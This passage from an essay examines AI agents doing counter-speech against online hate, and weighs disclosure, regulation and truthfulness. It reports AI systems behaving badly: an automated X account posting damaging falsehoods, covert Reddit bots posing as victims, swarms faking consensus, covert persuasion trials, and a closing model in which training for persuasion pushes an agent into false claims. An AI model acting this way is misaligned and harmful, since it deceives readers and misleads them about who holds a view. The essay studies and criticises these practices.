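So it matters who refuses the presumption. If a resident asks "What do you mean, locals?", the poster loses one of the people he claimed to speak for, but he loses nobody if a bot asks, because he never needed its agreement. Onlookers may notice the presumption and refuse it themselves, which has some value, but then they have blocked it and the bot has only pointed it out.

Those who run an online space are an exception. A Facebook group can decide what it accepts as normal, and its own bot can state that decision with the group's authority, much as a no-smoking sign does. An outside operator's agent lacks that authority. Blocking also makes people think about a hidden insult by exposing it, whoever does the blocking. A machine could be as good as anyone at the quieter method that Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson describe, which is to take the truth for granted in turn, for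 example by mentioning "the overwhelming safety of vaccines" while talking about something else.

Standing with the people attacked is the hardest part of counter-speech to automate. When a neighbour writes "I'm glad you moved in", the family on Mill Lane learns that one more person on the street is on their side and will say so where the attacker can see it. A machine doesn't live on the street and risks nothing by speaking. One counter-speaker told Mun and colleagues that support from other people brought the sense that "I'm not the only one who thinks this." An AI agent can write equally warm words even if nobody thinks this. It could, however, pass on real support from people, for instance by posting that 140 residents have signed a letter of welcome.

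If Waldron is right about the harm of hate speech, then counter-speech against it works mainly by reassuring its targets, as Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson point out. Reassurance is the job machines are least suited to, so the claim that they can answer well enough is much more plausible for false statements than for hate. The field trials don't show how much this matters in practice, because they counted slurs, deletions and likes. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson warn that convenient measures like these need a demonstrated link to the harm people care about.

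### When every side has an agent

Even if an agent answers well, nothing in the argument limits who may choose its cause. Any operator can sincerely reason, "My cause is good, so I may automate." Campaigners against vaccines, for example, believe that they are protecting children. Unless someone has the power to decide which causes are good, allowing automation for good causes in practice allows it for all causes, and many people would be uneasy about giving a platform or a government that power.

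Defenders of automation can reply, with some justification, that free speech has always worked this way, and that their opponents already use bots, so restraint only gives those opponents an advantage. But a platform can enforce a ban on all automated persuasion by establishing that an account is automated. If the ban exempted good causes, moderators would also have to decide which causes are good.

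Automation also removes an unplanned check on counter-speech campaigns, because an operator with an AI agent doesn't have to persuade anyone to take part. The German group #ichbinhier depended on many members who were willing to write. A cruel or silly campaign would have trouble finding that many volunteers, and those it found could stay away when they disliked the choice of target.

The operator also cannot be sure that an automated agent will support the cause it was built to promote. In January 2025, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that FactFinderAI, an automated account on X meant to argue Israel's case, had also been antagonizing pro-Israel users and posting falsehoods that damaged its own side, including a denial that an Israeli family had been murdered in the attack of 7 October 2023. A volunteer who believed in the cause would be very unlikely to make that mistake, but an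 agent can keep making it until somebody reads its output.

When several operators automate their replies, they may end up competing on spending. In a simple model, winning all of a thread's readers is worth *V* to each of two sides, and each side's share of the readers equals its share of the replies. If one side spends *x* and the other *y*, at the same price per reply, the first side's net gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*, which is greatest when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. The same reasoning applies to the other side, so each spends *V*/4. They split the readers evenly, as they would have with one reply each, but have spent *V*/2 between them. With ten sides, total spending rises to nine-tenths of *V*.

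Real readers don't divide their attention so mechanically, and many would leave. But the model explains why each side would keep paying even though neither gets ahead. A group that can't afford its share does worse than before. One person surveyed by Mun and colleagues didn't want an AI tool for roughly this reason, expecting "both of our AI tools going back and forth indefinitely".

In a 2026 *Science* article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned of AI-run personas that coordinate with one another, adapt to the people they interact with and fake consensus. An operator who ran counter-speech through many accounts would use much the same techniques, whatever cause they supported.

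Automated counter-speech might crowd out human speakers. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues borrow the phrase "censorship by noise" for what could happen if AI replies flooded a platform and drowned out real conversation. I think suspicion that other users are bots could also drive people away, and that suspicion already exists.

Research has found that people who knew Twitter well were more likely to think that accounts they disagreed with were bots. If counter-speech agents became common, someone who had just posted abuse could dismiss a real person's objection as a bot's. Suspicion of bots can also deter people from objecting, as some of those surveyed by Mun and colleagues hadn't answered hate because they suspected that a bot had written it.

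An experienced counter-speaker compared AI replies to online petitions, which became so common that they encouraged a passive feeling of "I've already done my bit". There is little evidence that AI replies crowd out human effort in this way. The Civilbot interviews contained evidence for and against it, and nobody seems to have studied a community where AI counter-speech agents are a normal part of life.

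### Governments as operators

Several philosophers want governments to do more counter-speech. Lepoutre describes Corey Brettschneider and Katharine Gelber's argument that the state has authority that private citizens lack, and that if it speaks up, the burden no longer falls on the targets. The state's tools include speeches by politicians, school syllabuses, monuments and grants to civil rights groups.

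None of these involves looking for individual citizens who have said the wrong thing, which an agent has to do. A minister who condemns racism from a podium isn't replying to anyone in particular, but when a government's agent answers a woman's post about the housing list, she learns that the government reads her posts and has a view on them. Clear labelling wouldn't help, and might make the message more frightening.

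Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues warn that authoritarian governments could use the detection software to watch dissidents, and that hostile groups could use the same technology to mass-produce abuse against anyone who speaks up. Williams (2025), in *Exploring AI Counterspeech Tools for Content Moderation*, reports a related fear among creators on Chinese platforms that platforms would use AI counter-speakers to suppress controversial discussion and healthy criticism. A government that wants to correct a falsehood can usually publish the facts for everyone, as Lepoutre's positive counter-speech would recommend, without answering anybody by name.

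### People who write with help

AI can help write counter-speech while a person decides whether to post it, which is a middle position between leaving the work to volunteers and handing it to agents. Most counter-speakers seem to want something like this. In the study by Mun and colleagues, experienced counter-speakers were interested in software that finds hate more efficiently, but they wanted full control of everything after that. Less experienced users were more willing to let a machine do the whole job.

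Williams's team asked 15 creators, whose followings ranged from about 1,500 to more than two million, to consider three AI designs. The creators thought that an AI replying on its own could keep up with a flood of comments and stay calm in factual disputes, but that it would blur who was responsible and might damage their followers' trust. They preferred a co-writing assistant, though some expected it to take up their time. They also saw promise in an AI that invites followers to respond, because people find human replies more credible, but they worried about pestering uninterested followers and drawing in people who would make the fight worse.

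Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, built a co-writing tool and tried it on ten people. The user pastes in a hateful comment and has to add some ideas of their own. A language model then offers three drafts, which the user can edit. Each participant answered three hateful messages unaided and then answered the same three with the tool. Other participants later rated the replies out of five:

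| | Unaided | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.11 | 3.98 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.29 | 3.60 |
| Average writing time | 2.5 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

Everyone wrote unaided first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The raters also agreed only weakly. The extra time is more surprising, because Schmidt and Koch had expected the tool to save time. Four participants became more willing to post their replies, two became less willing and four didn't change.

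The tool seemed to preserve participants' sense of responsibility. One felt like "the one carrying the whole responsibility for that statement", because the idea had been theirs. The tool was less successful at preserving their voice. Schmidt and Koch had instructed the model to prioritise its default guidelines, including empathy, over users' requests. Participants who asked for sarcasm or plain judgement often didn't get it, and some who belonged to the groups under attack found the sympathetic phrases false. One objected to "I understand where you're coming from" because it wasn't true of them. This raises the question of who chooses the tone, as well as who chooses the cause. Schmidt and Koch suggest letting users pick from several approaches, such as factual correction, solidarity or setting a boundary.

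People may not need more help with wording their replies. Park had GPT-4o draft replies to 1,000 real abusive comments, using either a one-line prompt or an elaborate one based on psychological research. Three trained coders preferred the one-line prompt's drafts for all but the mildest comments. If a single line gets a usable draft, people who don't know what to say can already find help. Help with wording does nothing for the 73% who doubted that replying would have an impact, and little for those who feared abuse.

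The middle position can also become automation in practice, as can an agent whose replies people approve in a hurry. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues worry that people will accept suggestions without much thought, and one respondent told Mun and colleagues that an AI tool would provide "some plausible deniability" if a reply caused trouble. Requiring users to contribute an idea first, as Schmidt and Koch did, is a reasonable safeguard, but it limits how many replies anyone can write.

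Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues recommend that AI help formulate arguments and point out contradictions, while people express empathy and solidarity. On Mill Lane, the council's labelled bot could post the letting figures whenever somebody in the group got them wrong. A resident, with or without help from a drafting tool, could tell the families that they were welcome. This approach would leave a lot of hate unanswered because it depends on a resident being willing to write.

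## Disclosure of who is arguing

A council bot that sounds honest because it is labelled may still leave readers uninformed. Its operator can tell them that the speaker is a machine, who runs it, what it is meant to achieve, and what information it has about them, or can disclose only one of these.

Suppose an account called Mill Lane Facts answers the post about refugees and the new flats. Its profile is labelled "automated account", so anyone who looks there knows that a machine wrote the reply. Readers don't know that a property developer pays for the account and wants the town to support a second block of flats. The man who wrote the post doesn't know that the software has used two years of his comments to infer that his mother is on the waiting list. The label is accurate but leaves out most of what he would want to know. The developer could instead post under its company name and let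 everyone assume that a press officer had written the reply.

Readers can usually see only part of the aim of counter-speech. They can tell that a reply to a slur disapproves of it, but not whether the operator wants the post deleted, wants onlookers to vote a certain way, or is collecting the answers for some other use.

Of the four, what an agent knows about its reader is the hardest to notice from outside. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people had 96 conversations with a chatbot, and in some of these the chatbot adapted its arguments to signals from their bodies. Participants found the adapted arguments much more persuasive before they knew about the sensing, and the advantage shrank after the researchers told them. The sample was very small, and the design can't show that telling them caused the change. A counter-speech agent would normally use someone's old posts instead of bodily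 signals, but the person it answers would be just as unaware that it was using them.

### What a hidden agent falsifies

People judge a reply partly by who wrote it, with good reason. Few readers of the Mill Lane thread will look up the council's lettings themselves, so they rely on what they know about the source, including whether it is competent and whether it gains from being believed. A developer might quote the figures correctly but leave out the ones that hurt its case. A reader who knew that a developer had written the reply would look for what was missing.

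An operator who invents the source of an argument prevents readers from considering who is really making it. In Munger's first trial, invented accounts sent the same rebuke, which clearly worked only when the account appeared to belong to a white man with many followers.

A reply that seems to come from a person is also evidence of what other people think. If fifty replies under the Mill Lane post objected to the word "parasites", each with a different name and profile picture, a reader would conclude that much of the town was annoyed. But if one operator's agents wrote all fifty, the replies would not be evidence of what the town thinks.

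A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose the reader starts out 50% sure that most of the town objects to such language, and each neighbour's objection is 1.1 times as likely to appear if most of the town objects as if most of it doesn't. A single objection should raise her confidence only to about 52%. But the ratios for independent objections multiply, and 1.1 to the power of 50 is about 117, so fifty objections should make her more than 99% sure.

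Real neighbours copy one another, so fifty of their replies should count for somewhat less than fifty independent opinions. Replies from fifty agents are no evidence of what the town thinks, because their operator would have posted the same replies whatever the town thought. The likelihood ratio for each reply is therefore exactly 1, and a reader who started at 50% should stay there.

If one operator runs fifty agents, marking every reply as automated would stop a reader from counting them as neighbours. She might still think they belong to fifty separate organisations, so she also needs to know that one operator runs them all. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that a small group could flood platforms with AI-written content to manipulate how much public support a view seems to have. Even a few covert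 accounts can mislead people about who is taking part in a discussion, as in the discontinued experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, whose tactics Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*

Making a view look more popular than it is can do harm even when the view is right. Someone who has doubts about the new flats but no hostility to refugees may keep quiet because he thinks the whole street is against him. A refugee family may count on support that isn't there. If the deception is discovered, people will have a reason to dismiss the neighbours who really did object.

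If a survey had found that 80% of residents dislike seeing refugees called parasites, the fifty agents would lead readers to a true belief about the town. But readers who rely on fake neighbours would believe the same thing if the survey had found the opposite. The operator could post the survey instead, and readers could check how many people had answered it and who had asked them.

### Whether it matters who wrote an argument

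Some people would say it doesn't matter who is arguing, because an argument is as good as its premises and logic. On this view, an AI label just gives people an excuse to ignore a point they can't answer.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming the source of a comment biased people's judgements of whether the comment contained a fallacy, and biased language models' judgements less. Someone who distrusts AI might well find a fault in a sound argument because it is labelled as written by AI.

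Readers who aren't told who wrote a message tend to guess, so hiding the author doesn't get them to judge the argument alone. When Gallegos and colleagues gave people an AI-written message without a label, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* suspected AI when a comment was polished or generic, and a person when it had typos or strong feeling. They also ranked comments with no disclosed source last, below comments labelled as AI. Without an honest label, then, readers often guess wrong, and an operator can steer their guess by adding a few typos.

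The objection also applies only to replies that are arguments. A message such as "I'm glad you moved in" is not an argument, and it has no value unless a real neighbour wrote it.

Anonymity is a more serious difficulty. People have always argued under false names, sometimes for their own safety, and few would call that dishonest. But an ordinary pseudonym still belongs to one person who holds the view, as readers assume, and they would be wrong to assume this about an agent. A group that faces reprisals could reasonably withhold its members' names while disclosing that the account is automated, that volunteers run it, and what they want. Readers would then have to take the description of the volunteers on trust, which is a drawback, but a smaller one than believing in people who don't exist.

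### What an AI label costs

Operators' more practical worry is that a label might weaken a helpful message. If a correction about vaccines persuades fewer parents once they know a machine wrote it, disclosure could do harm.

Gallegos and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each read one message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −1.7 to 2.0.

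So an AI label probably reduces the effect of a message like these by less than two points, though older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers also chose subjects on which people had weak views, and they called the AI an expert, which may have made it more persuasive. But many people who post about refugees have strong views, and operators would seldom introduce their bots to them as experts.

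In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 participants against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5, and what people had been told made no significant difference. However, the researchers never said that the expert was human. When they later asked for comments, only 45% of the participants who had been told they were talking to an expert clearly described a person, and 21% suspected an AI.

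A more recent experiment did find that disclosure made the AI less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in the US and UK who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them over three rounds. Some knew that it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by 7.1 points among those who knew and by 12.9 among those who thought they were talking to a person. Participants also saw the supposed person as more neutral than the AI, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

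Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of everyone who had been told they were. That makes sense for a study of what people do when they believe they are talking to a person, but an operator who passed its agent off as human would have to count the doubters too. If those 87 had not changed their minds, the average fall among people told they were talking to a human would have been about 8.8 points, less than two points more than among people told it was an AI. If the doubters had changed as much as the people who knew it was an AI, the gap would have been about four points. The advantage of pretending is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the headline figures, and this does not account for what happens when the pretence fails in public.

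Other researchers have found the opposite effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with people about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing no point in trying to persuade a machine. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* likewise reports experiments in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought an AI had written the message.

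Topic may explain part of the disagreement, since people have much less at stake in when they exercise than in their health. Attitudes to AI may also have worsened since the earlier experiments, as Ballot and colleagues suggest. Whatever the reason, an operator can't assume that an AI label will make a factual correction ineffective. Most of this evidence suggests that the label would reduce the correction's effect little or not at all.

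Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That makes sense, because a photograph persuades people largely because of where it came from, and an image that nobody photographed isn't evidence that anything happened. A neighbour's message of welcome also depends on its origin, unlike a list of letting figures. The experiments on text mostly used factual arguments, so they probably understate how much a label would weaken messages of solidarity. But a label would weaken those messages only by correcting the false impression that a person had offered support.

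### Disclosing the aim

Disclosing a chatbot's goal to people has a much larger effect than disclosing that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The three groups differed only in the disclosure they saw. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and the third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

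The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The AI label had so little effect partly because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In the group without a label, 98 to 99% said so afterwards. A short reply on social media gives fewer clues, so people might learn more from a label there.

The result supports the worry about beneficial messages, since the chatbot lost half of its influence. Whether that is a loss for the people it talked to depends on why they were less persuaded. If they discounted the evidence because they remembered that an advocate picks it, they were judging better than before. If they ignored facts they would otherwise have accepted because they were irritated, disclosure did some harm. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more and found the chatbot more manipulative,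 but they were not significantly angrier. This fits the first explanation better, though it doesn't rule out the second.

An honest operator might lose less than half of the persuasive effect. The instructions in this experiment included an order to conceal the goal, which would put most people off, and the design can't separate that reaction from the effect of knowing the goal. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a plain warning that the AI would try to change people's minds had no detectable effect, though the experiment was too small to rule out that the warning halved the AI's persuasive effect.

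Commercial disclosures seem to do less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose a book with help from a chatbot that promoted a fifth of the catalogue. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% chose a promoted book, not significantly fewer than without them. Similarly, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people using a flattering chatbot, found that explicit warnings made people think less of the chatbot but had limited effect on whether it swayed them. People may need to know which way an AI is steering them, and how, before they can resist.

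Disclosing whose side an agent is on may also make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less successful at correcting them if the researchers had first told them it was politically biased. In the published version, the stronger form of that message also left people less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again. An operator with a known political position should expect a similar effect, and its opponents will probably accuse it of bias whether or not it discloses anything.

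The operator's reputation is also at stake. In the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, participants who saw the instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the US and UK imagined a campaign contacting them and rated it lower both for trying to persuade them and for using AI. An operator could take these findings as a reason not to disclose, but they are also a fair indication of how people would feel if they found out later.

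A defender of secrecy could still argue that some messages matter enough to justify a hidden aim. If disclosure halves the number of parents whom an agent persuades to vaccinate their children, some children will catch measles as a result. This is a serious objection, and the small drawbacks of an AI label don't answer it. But an exception for beneficial messages would have the same flaw as an exception for good causes, since every operator would claim it and readers couldn't tell which hidden agents deserved it.

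None of these experiments tested a public reply to someone who had just posted hate. The Polish trial used an account that identified itself as a bot, and Bär and colleagues used accounts that passed for ordinary users, but neither team compared the two. How much disclosure reduces the effectiveness of counter-speech is still unknown, although a field experiment could measure it by randomly assigning the label.

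A full disclosure can be short. The council's bot might begin, "This is an automated reply from the council's housing office. We correct false figures about lettings. This account has read your post and no other information about you." The disclosure should appear in the reply itself, because most onlookers will never open the bot's profile.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion over a much longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

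| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Equivalent on a question with two answers | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The two treatments differed in much more than openness, so the trial can't show that openness persuades better than secrecy, or that an operator loses nothing by being honest. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and some people may hardly ever have mentioned it. When they did, they probably wanted help with something else, and the chatbot couldn't press the point without revealing its purpose. The open conversation presented the policy to everyone and stayed on it. It also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. Since everyone knew they were using a chatbot, the trial also can't show what happens when a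 machine passes for a person.

Isolating the effect of disclosure requires keeping the conversation the same and changing only what people know about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did that, and openness about the aim halved the effect. If openness also halved the effect in the trial by Velez and colleagues, the other differences must have made the open conversation about twenty times as effective as the covert argument, because the open conversation's effect was still about ten times as large in standard deviations.

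Velez and colleagues think that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into openly persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users. A counter-speech agent built with good intentions also can't make a stranger sit through a long discussion, and most of the Reddit users whom Foote and colleagues invited to one did not accept.

The trial gives operators at least some reason to doubt that hiding their aim gains them much. Eight weeks of secret argument achieved very little, and the operator would still have had to explain itself if anyone had found out.

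### What the law requires

The main European and Californian rules each cover only some of the four things an operator could disclose:

| Rule | Machine | Operator | Aim | Knowledge of the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | No | No | Only emotion recognition and biometric categorisation |
| EU rules on political advertising | No | Yes | That it is a political advertisement | Main targeting criteria, if personal data are used |
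| California's bot law | Only for some deceptive sales and election messages | No | No | No |

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the article also covers synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people by physical traits).

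The EU amended the Act a few days before that date. The law firm Cobalt reports that the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, while Article 50 kept its August date. The regulation did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), but it gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to label their output, according to the accountancy firm EY. The European Commission has also published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content.

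It is not obvious how these rules apply to counter-speech. A bot that replies to someone's post seems to be interacting with that person, but it is less clear whether it is also interacting with others who read the exchange. Under a separate rule in the Act, anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator whose staff approved each reply might try to rely on that exception, even if each review took only a few seconds.

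The EU's rules on political advertising are closer to what the argument for disclosure supports. Advertisers must label political advertisements, name the sponsor and, where they have used personal data, explain the main criteria for choosing the audience. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that these rules do not cover AI chatbots, and suggest modelling chatbot rules on them.

California's law is much narrower. Section 17941 of the state's Business and Professions Code prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity only if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A bot that posed as a neighbour and defended refugees would normally fall outside the law. A bot that posed as a voter and said only true things about a candidate probably would too. An operator that clearly discloses the bot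 is not liable.

California's law defines a bot as an account on which "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). This leaves another gap, because an operator could argue that an account with a human approving every post doesn't qualify. The law also exempts companies that provide online platforms.

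Assembly Bill 410, which would amend the law, has been stuck in committee since August 2025. It would extend the law's definition of a bot to any largely automated account or application that a reasonable person could mistake for a human (AGORA, *California AB 410*, 2025). That definition would suit language models better, since they are far more convincing than the bots of 2019.

Platforms' rules about whom a bot may contact can be stricter than the law. Twitter's 2017 automation rules prohibited automated replies triggered by a keyword search alone, even from openly automated accounts. Bluesky tells developers to let bots reply only to people who have tagged them. An agent that searched for hateful posts and replied to them would break rules like these no matter how much its operator disclosed.

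## Honesty in what the machine says

The council's bot could disclose everything about itself and still get the number of flats wrong. It could also mislead people without stating anything false. Suppose the council's records show that refugee families got 4 of last year's 212 flats and that all four were among the six largest. Suppose too that nobody has studied how refugees affect waiting times. A reply to the Mill Lane post could then be dishonest in at least five ways (all invented):

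| Kind of dishonesty | Reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "No refugee family got a council flat last year." | Four did |
| Invented life history | "I waited nine years for my flat and never blamed refugees." | Software has never waited for a flat |
| One-sided selection | "Refugee families got just 4 of 212 flats." | True, but they got four of the six largest |
| Overstated confidence | "Refugees make no difference to anyone's wait. That's settled." | Nobody has studied it |
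| Empty threat | "Your employer will see this." | Nobody plans to show the employer |

Giving the machine a made-up personal history is tempting for an operator because readers can't check it the way they can look up a figure. Covert accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView even posed as victims.

Whether a warning is honest depends on what the operator knows and intends. The suspension warnings in the trial by Yildirim and colleagues were true, because Twitter had suspended someone the user followed. A bot that writes "your employer will see this" is usually making a prediction without any basis. If the operator means to contact the employer, the warning is honest, but it is also a real threat.

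### True but one-sided

Most counter-speech is one-sided, and it would be odd to demand otherwise. Someone who objects to the word "parasites" doesn't owe the thread a balanced essay on housing policy. A workable test is whether the missing fact would change a reader's answer to the question the reply addresses. If the claim is that refugees are taking the flats, replying with "4 of 212" is fair to a couple waiting for a one-bedroom flat but badly misleading to a family of six waiting for one of the largest.

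Software makes it easier to select favourable evidence. A resident who defends refugees uses the handful of facts they know, whereas a model can search through hundreds and keep the most favourable. If twenty studies test for an effect that doesn't exist, about one will get a positive result by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and an agent could cite that study accurately under every post.

An agent can also be selective about whom it answers. If each side in a local election posts a hundred falsehoods and the agent corrects only one side's, every reply may be accurate, but regular readers will still conclude that one side lies far more than the other.

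### Whose beliefs count

A person lies by asserting something they believe to be false in order to deceive. People disagree about whether language models believe anything. Even if they do, what a model writes for an operator is poor evidence of what it believes, because the same model will argue on request that refugees lengthen the waiting list and, a minute later, that they don't.

The operator's beliefs could stand in for the model's, just as a company's beliefs stand in for its spokesman's when he reads out a statement. This works for prepared messages, because someone at the organisation wrote and approved each sentence. It works badly for contextualised replies, because the operator believes in the cause but has no view about a sentence that nobody there has read. For example, FactFinderAI's operator presumably did not believe the account's denial that an Israeli family had been murdered.

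It seems fairer to judge an operator by what it should have known, including how often its model makes things up, than by what it believed. If beliefs alone counted, a made-up statistic that no employee had seen could never be a lie, and operators would be safer from the charge of lying the less they read of their models' output.

### A stricter standard than for people

Evans and colleagues take roughly this approach in *Truthful AI* (2021). They distinguish an honest system, which asserts only what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids asserting falsehoods whatever it believes. They propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An inspector can apply this standard by checking the statement against the evidence that was available, without deciding what the machine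 believed. A bot would be negligent if it gave a lettings figure without checking the council's website, but not if it copied a figure that the council later corrected.

People seldom hold one another to this standard. If a neighbour misremembers the lettings in a Facebook argument, most people would treat it as a mistake and leave it there. Evans and colleagues argue that because AI differs from people, we can set more precise standards for it and raise them over time. Unlike a neighbour, an agent has no reputation on the street to lose, can argue with more than a few dozen people, and can be expected to look everything up.

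*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, rules out even the white lies that many people think harmless, such as pretending to like a present. One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

Somebody has to decide what is false, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship. Counter-speech is especially exposed to this risk because it deals with contested subjects. The council's lettings are easy to check, but whether immigrants "pay their way" depends on which immigrants, over how many years, and which public services the calculation includes. An agent can avoid many of these disputes by leaving out what it can't support, since it doesn't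 have to reply at all.

Some operators will object that their opponents lie freely, so a strict standard would handicap the honest side. The size of that handicap would depend on whether false claims persuade people better than true ones.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults had text conversations with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. The models ranged from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Participants could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average.

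The researchers varied the models' instructions, training and information about the participant. They used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Of all the claims, 81% scored above 50 out of 100, a lenient threshold.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
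|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing whichever of 12 draft replies a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

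The first three changes made the models more persuasive and less accurate. The fourth made them more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Among models that the researchers had given the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Among commercial models, larger and newer ones were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.

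Personalisation added less than half a point. An operator would probably gain very little by searching a stranger's posting history for better arguments, at least with models like these.

Accuracy probably fell because the AI made more claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the strategies they tested, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar link in their later comparison of AI with elite debaters.

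The 2025 team estimated which combinations of model, training and instructions were most persuasive. Conversations using those combinations contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Multiplying these averages gives about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive combinations and 0.9 overall, or about seven times as many inaccurate claims but only about three times as many accurate ones.

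The false claims do not seem to have been especially persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when it had the ordinary instruction to use facts. That was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

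### How an agent drifts into falsehood

Training an agent only to persuade could make it less truthful even if nobody wants it to lie. Suppose a model knows ten relevant facts for certain, any further claims it makes are right half the time, and each claim moves the reader 0.3 points whether or not it is true. If the model stops at ten claims, it moves the reader 3 points and makes no errors. If it goes on to 25, it moves the reader 7.5 points, but about 30% of its claims are false. Training that rewards only persuasion will favour making all 25 claims.

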